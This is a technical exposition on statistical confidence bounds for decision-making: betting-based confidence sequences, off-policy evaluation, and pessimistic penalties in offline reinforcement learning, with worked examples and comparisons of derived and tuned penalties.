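Hoeffding's score does not depend on how much the rewards vary. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas replace it with the wealth of a gambler who bets that $m$ is not the true mean. The gambler starts with one unit and multiplies it by $1+\lambda(X-m)$ after each reward $X$. If $m$ is the true mean, the game is fair. If the gambler still becomes rich, $m$ is probably wrong, and we discard it once the wealth reaches $1/\delta$.

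Suppose half of A's 100 rewards were 0.6 and half were 0.8. With a bet of λ = 1.4 fixed in advance, the gambler's wealth reaches at least 20 against every candidate up to 0.67. The lower bound at δ = 0.05 is therefore 0.67, whereas Hoeffding's one-sided bound is 0.578. This large bet works because no reward fell far below the average. A single reward of 0 would have reduced the gambler's wealth against 0.67 by 94%.

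In practice the gambler adjusts λ as estimates of the mean and variance improve. The guarantee holds for any betting strategy in which each bet depends only on past rewards, though poor bets make the interval wider. For a fixed sample size, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas derive a related interval that doesn't require knowing the variance beforehand. At δ = 0.05, its half-width approaches 2.7 true standard errors in large samples.

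### The self-normalized bound in linear bandits

In a linear bandit, each option has a vector $x$ of $d$ known features, and its value is $x^\top\theta^*$ for an unknown vector $\theta^*$. Trying one option therefore gives information about others. When an algorithm chooses options based on past results, the noise in those results affects which features' effects it can estimate precisely.

Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári proved the standard bound for this setting in 2011. Let $V_t=\kappa I+\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, where $x_i$ are the features of the option tried in round $i$ and κ is a small positive number that stabilizes the least-squares estimate $\hat\theta_t$. With probability at least 1−δ, every option in every round satisfies

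$$|x^\top\hat\theta_t-x^\top\theta^*|\le\beta_t\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x},\qquad \beta_t=\sigma\sqrt{\log\frac{\det V_t}{\delta^2\kappa^d}}+\sqrt\kappa\,S.$$

Here σ measures the size of the noise (1/2 is enough for rewards between 0 and 1) and $S$ is an upper limit on the length of θ*. The name "self-normalized" refers to dividing the error by a measure of precision computed from the same data. The proof again averages a supermartingale over a normal distribution and applies Ville's inequality. If there is only one feature and it always equals 1, the first term of $\beta_t$ gives the closed form above, with κ in place of $r$.

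With ten features, vectors of length at most 1, κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first term can reach 8.7σ after 10,000 rounds. Much of this comes from covering every possible feature vector at once. Even with normal noise and trials planned in advance, a bound that did so would need a multiplier of about 4.3. The bound's validity does not imply that algorithms perform better with multipliers this large.

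### Valuing one policy with another policy's data

A hospital or website may want to know how well a new policy would have done, given records made under an old one. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new policy's value by giving each record an importance weight,

$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{h(a\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $h$ is the logging policy that produced the records, $a$ is the action taken and $x$ is the situation. If the logging policy chose A 20% of the time and the new policy always would, records of A get a weight of 5 and all others get 0. The average of the weighted rewards is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value.

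Weighting also removes the bias from adaptive sampling. Suppose the algorithm in the earlier two-round example has an 80% chance of retrying its option after a success and a 20% chance after a failure. The plain average has an expected value of 0.425. If we multiply the second reward by 1/0.8 after a success or 1/0.2 after a failure, count it as 0 if the algorithm tries something else, and divide the total by two, the expected value is exactly 0.5.

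Weighting makes the rewards noisier. If A succeeds 70% of the time, a single unweighted reward has a variance of 0.21, but a weighted reward in the 20% example has a variance of 3.01.

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, apply the betting construction to weighted rewards. For each candidate value $v$, a gambler's wealth changes after every record by a factor of

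$$1+\lambda_1(w-1)+\lambda_2(wR-v),$$

where $R$ is the reward. The bet on $w-1$ has an expected gain of zero, because the weights always average 1. It still helps, because it can offset some of the noise that the weights add to $wR$. In simulations, coverage approached the intended 95% with this bet and stayed unnecessarily high without it. The method assumes independent records, a fixed logging policy with known probabilities, rewards between 0 and 1, and a known upper limit on the weights.

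One use of confidence sequences is what Karampatziakis and colleagues call gated deployment. The old policy stays in use while the analyst tracks a confidence sequence for the new policy's advantage. The analyst switches to the new policy once the lower bound is above zero, or discards it if the upper bound falls below zero. In a test on classifying handwritten digits, where the new policy was better by about 0.17, a decision took 657 records with a 99% sequence, compared with 440 in an experiment that ran both policies. The off-policy method was slower, but it would not have exposed anyone to a worse new policy during the test.

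### Using a reward prediction

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) relaxes several of these assumptions. The logging policy may change in response to the data already collected, and the weights need no known upper limit. The paper's intervals depend on the observed variance instead of the largest possible weight. This matters when, for example, a trial gives a treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all the weights are then 5 or less, but the largest possible weight is 1,000.

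They also reduce the noise with a prediction $\hat r$ of each reward. In its simplest form, this doubly robust method replaces the weighted reward by

$$w\,(R-\hat r(x,a))+\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid x)\,\hat r(x,a').$$

The expected value is the same for any prediction, because the terms containing $\hat r$ cancel on average. A bad prediction can therefore widen the interval but not invalidate it. In the example with a weight of 5, predicting 0.7 for A reduces the variance from 3.01 to 1.05. But the new quantity can be very negative when the weight is large, which could bankrupt the gambler, so Waudby-Smith and colleagues cap the prediction. A looser cap gives narrower intervals in large samples and wider ones in small samples.

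When a lower bound uses weighted rewards alone, its proof requires no limit on the rewards except that they are never negative. If a very high reward is missing from the data, the bound is too cautious but still valid. A rare, large negative reward breaks the guarantee, as it did for Hoeffding's inequality.

The logging policy must also give a positive probability to every action the new policy might take, and the analyst must know those probabilities. This excludes logs from UCB algorithms, which choose each action deterministically. Thompson sampling, which picks actions at random according to how likely each is to be best, qualifies if the analyst can calculate its probabilities. When the analyst has to estimate the probabilities, exact guarantees are usually impossible. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops approximate confidence sequences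 for such data. Comparing the actions of a simple bandit needs no weights, so a separate confidence sequence for each action works even with UCB logs.

### Finding the best policy while data arrive

Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, extends these methods to a choice among $m$ policies when someone else controls the data collection. Each policy gets a confidence sequence with failure probability δ/$m$, so all of them hold together by the union bound. The analyst drops a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. With probability at least 1−δ, this never eliminates the best policy, whenever the analyst looks. If the best policy leads the runner-up by Δ, the number of records needed to single it out grows like

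$$\frac{\log m+\log\log(1/\Delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Halving the lead therefore costs roughly four times as much data, while adding more policies costs little.

Despite the extra width, a sequential method can need fewer records because it allows a study to stop early. Molitor simulates studies sized to have a 90% chance of finding the best policy if its lead is as large as assumed. When the true lead was 25% larger than assumed, the sequential method needed about 20% fewer records on average. When the lead was two to three times larger, it needed 60% to 80% fewer.

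Molitor also reanalyses an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria that tested seven interventions to reduce the sharing of misinformation, plus a control. The method eliminated two interventions after about 1,000 users, and two more and the control by about 13,000. Three interventions remained: a nudge to think about accuracy, a set of tips from Facebook, and a pledge. The data did not establish which of these was best, but an institution that had to choose one could still pick the one with the highest lower bound.

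The guarantee assumes that each policy's value stays constant. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show in a simulation that a betting sequence that relies on this assumption fails after the value changes abruptly. They also provide a sequence that tracks the average value so far, which may differ from the policy's next value.

### When a fixed-sample bound is enough

Hoeffding's inequality needs no correction if the number of trials of each option did not depend on the rewards, for example because it was set in advance or determined by a budget or a calendar. For a few planned checks, Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound is enough. With five checks and an overall δ of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.3, which is similar to that of a confidence sequence. Covering every count up to 500 in the same way would raise the multiplier to 4.5, so a confidence sequence is much better for continuous monitoring.

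If the logging policy adapts but the total number of records is fixed, the analyst can use an interval for weighted rewards that Waudby-Smith and colleagues tune to that sample size. An ordinary interval around each option's average would still be invalid, because the number of trials of each option depends on its rewards. When nobody knows why data collection ended, the confidence sequence is safer, and near the sample size it was tuned for, it is only about 12% wider than the fixed-size interval.

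## Penalties in offline reinforcement learning

Many decisions affect later ones. The drug a doctor chooses today, for example, affects a patient's condition next week and the choices available then. Offline reinforcement learning tries to learn a good policy for such problems from a fixed dataset, with no new trials. The LCB rule carries over to this setting, but an error in evaluating a late decision can also lead to worse choices earlier in the sequence.

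*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the standard model, a Markov decision process. At each step the decision maker sees a state $s$, such as a patient's condition, and takes an action $a$. The decision maker then receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy π gives an action for each state, and its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average total reward it earns from state $s$ onwards.

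If the problem lasts $H$ steps, we can find the best policy by working backwards. Given the value $V_{h+1}$ of every state at step $h+1$, the Bellman update for step $h$ is

$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+E[V_{h+1}(s')],\qquad V_h(s)=\max_a Q_h(s,a),$$

where $r_h(s,a)$ is the expected reward. The values after the last step are zero. Problems with no fixed end multiply each reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay, so the total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. This limit acts as the horizon $H$, and is 100 when γ = 0.99.

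### How errors travel backwards

When only a dataset is available, averages over past records can replace the expectations, but the optimizer's curse inflates each maximum over these noisy averages. The update passes this error to the previous step, where another maximum adds to it. Suppose every state offers ten equally good actions that lead to the same next state, and each estimated reward has an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.05. Each step then adds about 0.077 to the overestimate, so after 20 steps the estimated value is about 1.5 too high.

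Such errors can also change the policy. Suppose one first action leads to state X and another leads to state Y. In X, one treatment has averaged 0.6 over 400 trials. In Y, another treatment succeeded in both of its two trials. The plain update values X at 0.6 and Y at 1, so the resulting policy takes the action that leads to Y. More records of the first step would not help, because the error comes from the second.

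*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this problem spurious correlation, because the policy and the errors come from the same data.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Their remedy subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ inside every update. Starting with $\hat V_{H+1}=0$, the algorithm works from the last step to the first:

1. For each state and action, estimate the reward plus the average of $\hat V_{h+1}$ over next states.
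2. Subtract $\Gamma_h(s,a)$.
3. Truncate the result to lie between 0 and $H-h+1$, the most that anyone could earn in the remaining steps. Call it $\hat Q_h(s,a)$.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and record that number as $\hat V_h(s)$.
5. Repeat for the previous step.

The penalties must be large enough that, with probability at least 1−δ, every estimate in the first step of the list is within $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ of its true expectation. In the example, Hoeffding penalties that cover both treatments at δ = 0.05 are 0.07 in X and 1.05 in Y. They lower the value of X to 0.53 and the value of Y to 0, so the algorithm chooses the action that leads to X.

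The guarantee has a short proof. Suppose all the penalties hold, let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy, and let π be any other policy to compare it with.

First, the true value of $\hat\pi$ is at least its estimated value. Each $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ is at most the true expected reward plus the true expectation of $\hat V_{h+1}$. So if $\hat V_{h+1}$ is at most the value of $\hat\pi$ at step $h+1$, then $\hat V_h$ is at most the value of $\hat\pi$ at step $h$. Both are zero after the last step, so by induction the bound holds at every step.

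Second, the estimate can't be far below the value of π. In each state, $\hat V_h(s)$ is at least $\hat Q_h$ for the action that π would take, and the penalty and the estimation error together lower $\hat Q_h$ by at most $2\Gamma_h$. Hence

$$V^\pi_h(s)-\hat V_h(s)\le 2\Gamma_h(s,\pi(s))+E\big[V^\pi_{h+1}(s')-\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big].$$

Applying this inequality to its own last term, step after step, and combining it with the first part gives

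$$V^\pi_1-V^{\hat\pi}_1\le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}E_\pi\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that π itself would produce. Jin and colleagues state the theorem for the best policy, but the argument works for any π. When there is only one step, the theorem reduces to the earlier bound of twice the best option's half-width.

### Data coverage of one good policy

States and actions that π never visits don't appear in the bound, however large their penalties. The dataset therefore needs to cover only one good policy well, and nobody has to know in advance which one. Without penalties, the first part of the proof fails, and the regret also depends on errors along the learned policy's path. That policy could reach almost any state, so older guarantees required data on everything that any policy might do.

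The usual measure of single-policy data coverage is

$$C=\max_{s,a,h}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}_h(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the probability that π produces state $s$ and action $a$ at step $h$, and $d^{\text{data}}_h(s,a)$ is the corresponding probability in the data. If π produced the data, $C$ is 1. In a bandit, $1/C$ is the best option's share of the records, as in the earlier results of Rashidinejad and colleagues.

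Even covering one policy can be a demanding requirement. Suppose past doctors chose the right action half the time, independently at each of 20 steps. If earlier actions have no effect on later states, $C$ is 2. If every history leads to a different state, only about one record in a million has the right action at every step, so $C$ is about a million.

Jin and colleagues allow past actions to depend on earlier results in any way, but they require each reward and next state to depend on the past only through the recorded state and action. A hospital record that omits something the doctor saw and acted on can break this condition.

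Sometimes the objective itself keeps the best policy close to the data. When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that data from the reference policy then cover the best policy to some degree, even if the next state is random. If the penalty per unit of divergence is 12 times the horizon, anything with a 1% chance under the best policy has at least a 0.08% chance under the reference policy. If the penalty per unit only equals the horizon, the guaranteed chance is below one in $10^{15}$, which is too small to be useful in practice.

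### Hoeffding-style and Bernstein-style penalties

In a sequential problem, each record contributes its reward plus the estimated value of the next state. This sum can be as large as $H$, so Hoeffding's half-width becomes $H$ times as large. A Bernstein-style penalty uses the standard deviation of these sums instead of their range. Liu gives both forms with explicit constants, for the problem with a KL charge:

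$$\Gamma^{\text{Hoeffding}}=H\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{2n}}+\frac{\sqrt2\,H\iota}{n},\qquad \Gamma^{\text{Bernstein}}=\max\left\{4\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{n}},\ \frac{16H\iota}{n}\right\},$$

$$\iota=\log\frac{8KHN^2}{\delta}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of records for the state and action in question, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their sums, $K$ is the number of state–action pairs, and $N$ is the total number of records.

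The factor $N^2$ arises because Hoeffding's inequality needs values fixed in advance, but the values of the next states come from the same data as the averages. The proof instead uses the values that would result from omitting the records for one pair and setting that pair's own value to each point on a fine grid. Those values are independent of the omitted records, so the inequality applies, and a union bound over the grid adds the extra factor.

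The main term of the Hoeffding penalty depends far more on the horizon than on the number of pairs or the failure probability δ. With 1,000 pairs, a horizon of 100, ten million records and δ = 0.05, ι is about 49. Doubling the horizon doubles the main term, while doubling the number of pairs increases it by less than 1% and cutting δ to 0.01 increases it by less than 2%. The failure probability therefore barely affects the size of these penalties, although it could reverse the choice between options A and B.

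The next table uses the same numbers with a standard deviation of 5. Values can range from 0 to 100.

| Records for the pair | Hoeffding penalty | Bernstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.5 | 78.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With few records, the second term of the Bernstein penalty dominates and makes that penalty the larger of the two. This term guards against rare outcomes that are not reflected in the estimated standard deviation.

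### Why the variance reduces the data needed

The advantage of the Bernstein form comes from adding penalties along a path. The total reward lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2$. By the law of total variance, the variances at the separate steps add up to this total, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the $H$ standard deviations sum to at most $\sqrt{H\cdot H^2}=H^{3/2}$. Hoeffding penalties contribute $H$ at every step, or $H^2$ in all. To bring the regret down to ε, the number of records must therefore grow like $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ with Bernstein penalties and like $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ with Hoeffding penalties.

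Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a theorem for problems with $S$ states and no fixed end. Up to logarithms, Bernstein penalties need

$$\frac{S\,C\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

records. The earlier analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues needed $H^5$ in place of $H^3$. One of the two extra factors came from the Hoeffding penalty. The other came from splitting the data into about $H$ batches so that every round of updates had fresh records. For a horizon of 100, removing both factors reduces the requirement 10,000-fold.

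Li, Shi and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Their bound holds at every accuracy level, even with far fewer records than unknown transition probabilities. One can therefore learn a good policy from data much too sparse to estimate the whole model.

"Optimal" here describes only how the required number of records grows. The paper's constant is about 3 million in the bound on how many records are enough and 1/25,088 in the bound on how many are too few. These differ by a factor of more than 70 billion, even without the logarithm, so a hospital could not use the theorem to decide how many patient records it needs.

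Liu tested the growth rates in simulations designed so that the bound on the loss grows like $H^3$ with Hoeffding penalties and $H^2$ with Bernstein penalties. The fitted exponents were 3.06 and 2.16. However, a method with no penalty lost less than either in the same simulations. Pessimism helps in a different kind of problem, where regularization toward the reference policy is weak and many inferior actions have about one record each. Liu proves that the method without a penalty then loses a constant fraction of the horizon, however large the dataset grows.

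### Whether the iteration converges

In a problem with no fixed end, the algorithm has to repeat the update until the values settle. The ordinary Bellman update is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two sets of estimates multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same answer from any starting point. With γ = 0.99, about 690 rounds reduce the error by a factor of 1,000.

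A Hoeffding penalty doesn't depend on the estimated values, so subtracting it preserves this property. A Bernstein penalty changes whenever the values change, and in November 2026 Liu showed that its exact form then matters. One natural version adds the two terms instead of taking the larger:

$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{n}}+\frac{H\iota}{n}.$$

Suppose 99 of 100 records for an action lead to the same next state and one leads to a better state, with ι = 16. If the discounted value of the better state rises by 10, the average rises by 0.1. But the standard deviation also rises, which increases the penalty by about 0.4, so the improvement in one possible outcome lowers the estimate for the action by about 0.3.

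An update with such negative effects need not be a contraction. A contraction requires the absolute values of the effects of all next states to sum to less than 1, and Liu found random examples in which they summed to 1.61. The iteration may still converge in such cases, but the usual argument for convergence doesn't apply.

Taking the larger of the two terms solves the problem. The standard deviation then affects the penalty only when it exceeds $4H\sqrt{\iota/n}$, and below that level the penalty is constant. As a result, no single outcome can raise the penalty faster than it raises the average. Liu proves that the resulting update is a contraction, as Li, Shi and colleagues had done for problems without the KL charge. In problems with a fixed number of steps, one backward pass is enough, so Li, Shi and colleagues add the two terms there without difficulty.

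### Elliptical penalties for linear models

Chen and colleagues point out that complete, sharp results exist only in relatively basic settings. Counting records for each state and action is hopeless if most states occur only once, so larger problems need a model that links them. In a linear Markov decision process, each state–action pair has a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ known features, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. Ordinary regression can then estimate the update. Jin and colleagues use the penalty

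$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the records for step $h$. It has the same shape as the self-normalized bound for linear bandits. The name "elliptical" refers to the fact that feature vectors with equal penalties form an ellipsoid. If every pair has a feature of its own, the penalty is $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$. If pairs share features, records of one reduce the penalty on others, so the data need to cover the combinations of features that a good policy produces, but not its exact states.

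The multiplier in the theorem is $\beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHN/\delta)}$, where $N$ is now the number of recorded sequences and $c$ is a constant the theorem does not specify. The data and the theorem therefore determine how the penalty varies between actions, but not its overall size. Jin and colleagues prove that, on some problems, every algorithm has regret at least proportional to the sum of the square-root terms along the best policy's path. Their proof does not show that the multiplier must be as large as $dH$.

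Using separate data for each step would reduce the factor $d$ to $\sqrt d$, because the values and the regression errors would no longer come from the same records. But each regression would have only $1/H$ of the data, so splitting helps only when the horizon $H$ is smaller than the number of features $d$.

### Valid sets that choose different policies

As with options A and B, different valid confidence sets can lead to different choices from the same data and δ. For linear contextual bandits, Li, Ma and Srebro compare a whole family of sets around the least-squares estimate, one for each $p\ge1$. With $p=2$ the set is an ellipsoid, and with $p=\infty$ it is a box. Taking the worst case over the set subtracts

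$$d^{1/p}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(d/\delta)}{n}}\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\bar\phi\big\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

from a policy's estimated value. Here $\bar\phi$ is the policy's average feature vector, Σ is the average of $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ in the data, and $\|v\|_q=(\sum_j|v_j|^q)^{1/q}$.

Suppose there are 100 features and 10,000 records, δ = 0.05, and Σ is the identity matrix. Option 1 has a 1 for the first feature and 0 for the rest. Option 2 has 0.1 for every feature. Their estimated values are 0.50 and 0.60.

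| Confidence set | Option 1: penalty | Option 1: LCB | Option 2: penalty | Option 2: LCB | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid ($p=2$) | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.21 | Option 2 |
| Box ($p=\infty$) | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.21 | Option 1 |

Li, Ma and Srebro argue for the box, whose regret bound is never worse than the bound for any other set in the family. They also prove that the box is the only set in the family that achieves the best possible worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors, in every class of problems they consider. The ellipsoid can require about $d$ times as many records when the difficulty lies in one feature, because its radius allows for errors in all $d$ features together.

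But the box's penalties depend on the coordinates the analyst chooses for the features. Rotating the features leaves the linear model and the ellipsoid's penalties unchanged but can change the box's penalties by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. If the analyst rotates the features so that option 2 lies along an axis, the box gives option 2 a lower bound of 0.56 and selects it. Li, Ma and Srebro acknowledge this dependence and suggest learning a good rotation from the data, which they leave for future work.

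Another choice is whether to penalize a policy as a whole or in each situation separately. Suppose a policy's feature vectors in two equally common situations are exact opposites. Any error in the parameters then cancels in the policy's average value, so the sets above give a penalty of zero. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a penalty in both situations, as if the true parameters could differ between them. These penalties are more cautious than necessary if the two situations stay equally common, but the method's guarantee also holds if one becomes more frequent.

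## Derived penalties compared with tuned ones

The theory of pessimistic value iteration shows which estimates deserve the largest penalties, but the penalties it justifies are often too large to use. Take a modest problem with $K$ = 1,000 state–action pairs, a horizon of 100 and a reward of at most 1 per step. Each pair has $n$ = 100 records, and δ is 0.05. Without its constants, a Hoeffding-style penalty that covers every pair is

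$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}}=100\sqrt{\frac{\log 20{,}000}{100}}\approx 31.$$

No action can earn more than 1 at the last step, so subtracting the penalty of 31 and truncating at zero gives every action a value of zero. The step before it then has no future value to add, so its actions also get zero, and this repeats back to the first step. The algorithm therefore has no basis for choosing between actions. Scaling the penalty to the number of remaining steps hardly helps, because only the last five steps then have values above zero. Reducing the penalty to 1 would require about a thousand times as much data.

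### Where the excess comes from

The next table builds the penalty up from a single decision.

| Version of the penalty | Size |
|---|---|
| One decision, one option | 0.17 |
| One decision, 1,000 options | 0.31 |
| Horizon of 100, 1,000 pairs | 31 |
| The same, with the explicit constants from Liu's Hoeffding penalty | 100 |
| Normal approximation, if the standard deviation is 5 | 2 |

The union bound over 1,000 pairs increases the penalty by less than a factor of two. Most of the growth comes from the horizon. With values between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality allows for a standard deviation as high as 50, which is ten times too large if the real figure is 5. Liu's constants then triple the result. A Bernstein penalty would be no better, because with so few records its second term alone is about 630.

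The last row is not a valid bound for this problem because it treats the next-state values as known. Still, it suggests that most of the 31 is there to guard against cases that rarely arise.

Some theorems leave a constant open, so whoever applies them has to pick it. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive a confidence set for a model of which answers different people prefer. Its radius contains log(1/δ), an unspecified constant, and a factor that can grow exponentially with the assumed size of the features and parameters. For their experiments they use a simpler radius,

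$$C_2\sqrt{\frac{(d_x+d_\phi)\,r}{n}},$$

where $d_x$ and $d_\phi$ are the numbers of features for people and answers, $r$ is the number of hidden factors that link them, and $n$ is the number of comparisons. They tried 1, 5 and 10 for $C_2$ and settled on 5, because smaller values gave little benefit from pessimism and larger ones made the policy too conservative.

This formula no longer includes the failure probability δ, but the omission changes the radius very little. With the 20 and 29 features and three factors used in the main simulation, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 would increase the main term of the derived radius by about 0.5%. By comparison, raising $C_2$ from 1 to 5 makes the radius five times as large.

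Neural networks present a harder problem, because nobody knows a valid bound of practical size for what a large network has learned.

### Disagreement times a weight

The usual substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting settings. Each predicts the next state and the reward, and their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere. Practitioners therefore subtract a weight λ times some measure of uncertainty from each predicted reward, and tune λ by trial and error. In theory the penalty should cover the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, but nobody can compute that distance without knowing the true distribution.

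In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) test how well six uncertainty measures track the true error. They first train models of simulated robots on data from one policy and apply them to data from others. In a second test, they train policies without any penalty, keep the five whose returns the model overestimates most, and replay their actions in the simulator. The second test is more relevant because it measures the errors a penalty has to catch. The table shows rank correlations with the true error for five of the measures. The sixth, the ensemble variance, did about as well as the standard deviation.

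| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, new data | HalfCheetah, overestimated policies | Hopper, new data | Hopper, overestimated policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the combined prediction | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise level that any network predicts | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
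| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Three of the measures rank errors fairly well. The other two, both from published methods, are close to useless on HalfCheetah. The better measures also detect model errors more reliably than they detect distance from the data. That can be an advantage, because a model is sometimes accurate far from the data, and a policy can then safely go there.

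Lu and colleagues then search for the best measure, weight, ensemble size and length of simulated trajectories on 12 datasets. The best weights range from 0.21 to 39.08, whereas the original search for MOPO, a well-known method of this kind, covered only 1 and 5. Some of that spread reflects the different units of the measures, but the weight still ranges from 0.99 to 37.28 across the six datasets for which the search selected the standard deviation. The tuned settings achieved an average score of 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO.

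A search like this requires measuring how well each candidate performs in the actual task, which is easy in a simulator but impossible for a hospital that has only its records. The fairer comparison for offline use probably uses a single setting for all 12 datasets, with the algorithm adjusting the weight during training to meet a fixed target. This setting scored 49.0, still 43% better than MOPO with a separate search for each dataset.

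The relative sizes of the penalties also matter, not just how well they rank errors. The standard deviation and the variance put predictions in nearly the same order, yet the variance never performed well on the Hopper datasets and gave large gains on HalfCheetah. Squaring a penalty makes large penalties much larger relative to small ones, and multiplying them all by the same weight can't correct this.

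Weights also vary when robots learn from camera images. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) use a weight of 10 on most datasets, 3 on data from random actions and 8 on one mixed dataset. They also test conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions that are missing from the data instead of measuring disagreement. The best weight for this method ranged from 0.5 to 20.

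In the same experiments, the disagreement penalty failed on narrow data. A model trained only on expert walking should have very high uncertainty about random movements, but its average there was 0.262, lower than the 0.341 for a model trained on mediocre walking. On the expert data, the method with the disagreement penalty scored 4.8 out of 100, while plain imitation scored 91.5. Raising the penalty's weight can't fix this, because the measured disagreement is low where the model's errors are large.

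Occasionally, using no penalty may work best. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use recorded data from many tasks to train agents that can adapt to new ones. They found that removing their conservative penalty hurt performance in many settings but slightly improved it on one task.

### The failure probability that a multiplier implies

Tuning a multiplier amounts to tuning δ, as Hsu, Kveton and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Regret Minimization*, point out. They study UCB1, a standard rule for online bandits. In a run of $T$ rounds, it adds

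$$c\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}$$

to the average of an option with $n$ trials, and the theory sets $c=1$. If we write the same bonus as $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$, the two match when

$$\delta=T^{-c^2}.$$

In the simplest test, one option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, and each run lasts 200 rounds. The theoretical multiplier corresponds to a δ of 0.5% and gives a regret of 10.0. The lowest regret, 4.2, occurs at a multiplier $c$ of about 0.3, which corresponds to a δ of 62%.

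The tuned bounds should fail much less often than 62% of the time. For rewards between 0 and 1, a $c$ of 0.3 puts the bound 1.95 standard errors from the average when the standard error is at its largest possible value, compared with 6.5 for the theoretical multiplier. At a fixed number of trials, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a one-sided failure to 15%, and the normal approximation puts it near 2.5%. The tuned rule is therefore close to an ordinary 95% interval, although the usual coverage does not strictly apply because the options are chosen adaptively.

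Hsu and colleagues also note that halving the width has the same effect as assuming a reward variance of 1/16 instead of 1/4. Readers therefore can't tell from a tuned multiplier whether the analyst is accepting more failures or assuming less noise.

The same conversion works for the penalty of 31. Multiplying it by $c$ changes the implied failure probability to

$$\delta_c=K\left(\frac{\delta}{K}\right)^{c^2}.$$

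This reaches 1 when $c$ is about 0.84, so reducing the penalty by only a sixth, to 26, removes the entire guarantee. But if the standard deviation is 5, a penalty of 26 is more than 50 standard errors and would almost never fail. The implied δ is an upper bound on the failure probability from a particular inequality, and the actual failure rate may be far lower.

Tuning can reduce regret substantially. In a set of linear bandit problems, it lowered the average regret from 341.8 to 49.1. But Hsu and colleagues tune the multiplier to minimize average regret on simulated problems from the distribution the algorithm will face. A multiplier that does well on average could do badly on an unusual problem, which the theoretical multiplier was meant to cover.

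### Making δ an input

In most offline methods δ is hidden inside the weight, and the designer has to fix that weight before training. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead train one network that takes δ as an input. For each state, action and δ, it estimates

$$Q(s,a,\delta)=\sup\{q:\;P(Q^*(s,a)\ge q)\ge 1-\delta\},$$

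where $Q^*$ is the value under the best policy and the probability refers to the random dataset. This is the highest number that still qualifies as a lower bound with coverage 1−δ. The penalty in each update is $\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ in its simplest form, so a single training run produces value estimates for every degree of pessimism.

The agent can then change δ while it acts. It keeps a belief about which δ gives values that best fit the rewards and states it has seen so far, draws a δ from that belief, and takes the action with the highest value at that level. If the agent is too cautious, it can adjust without retraining. The method outperformed earlier conservative methods on Atari games. Because it relies on observations made during use, it offers little help with one-time decisions.

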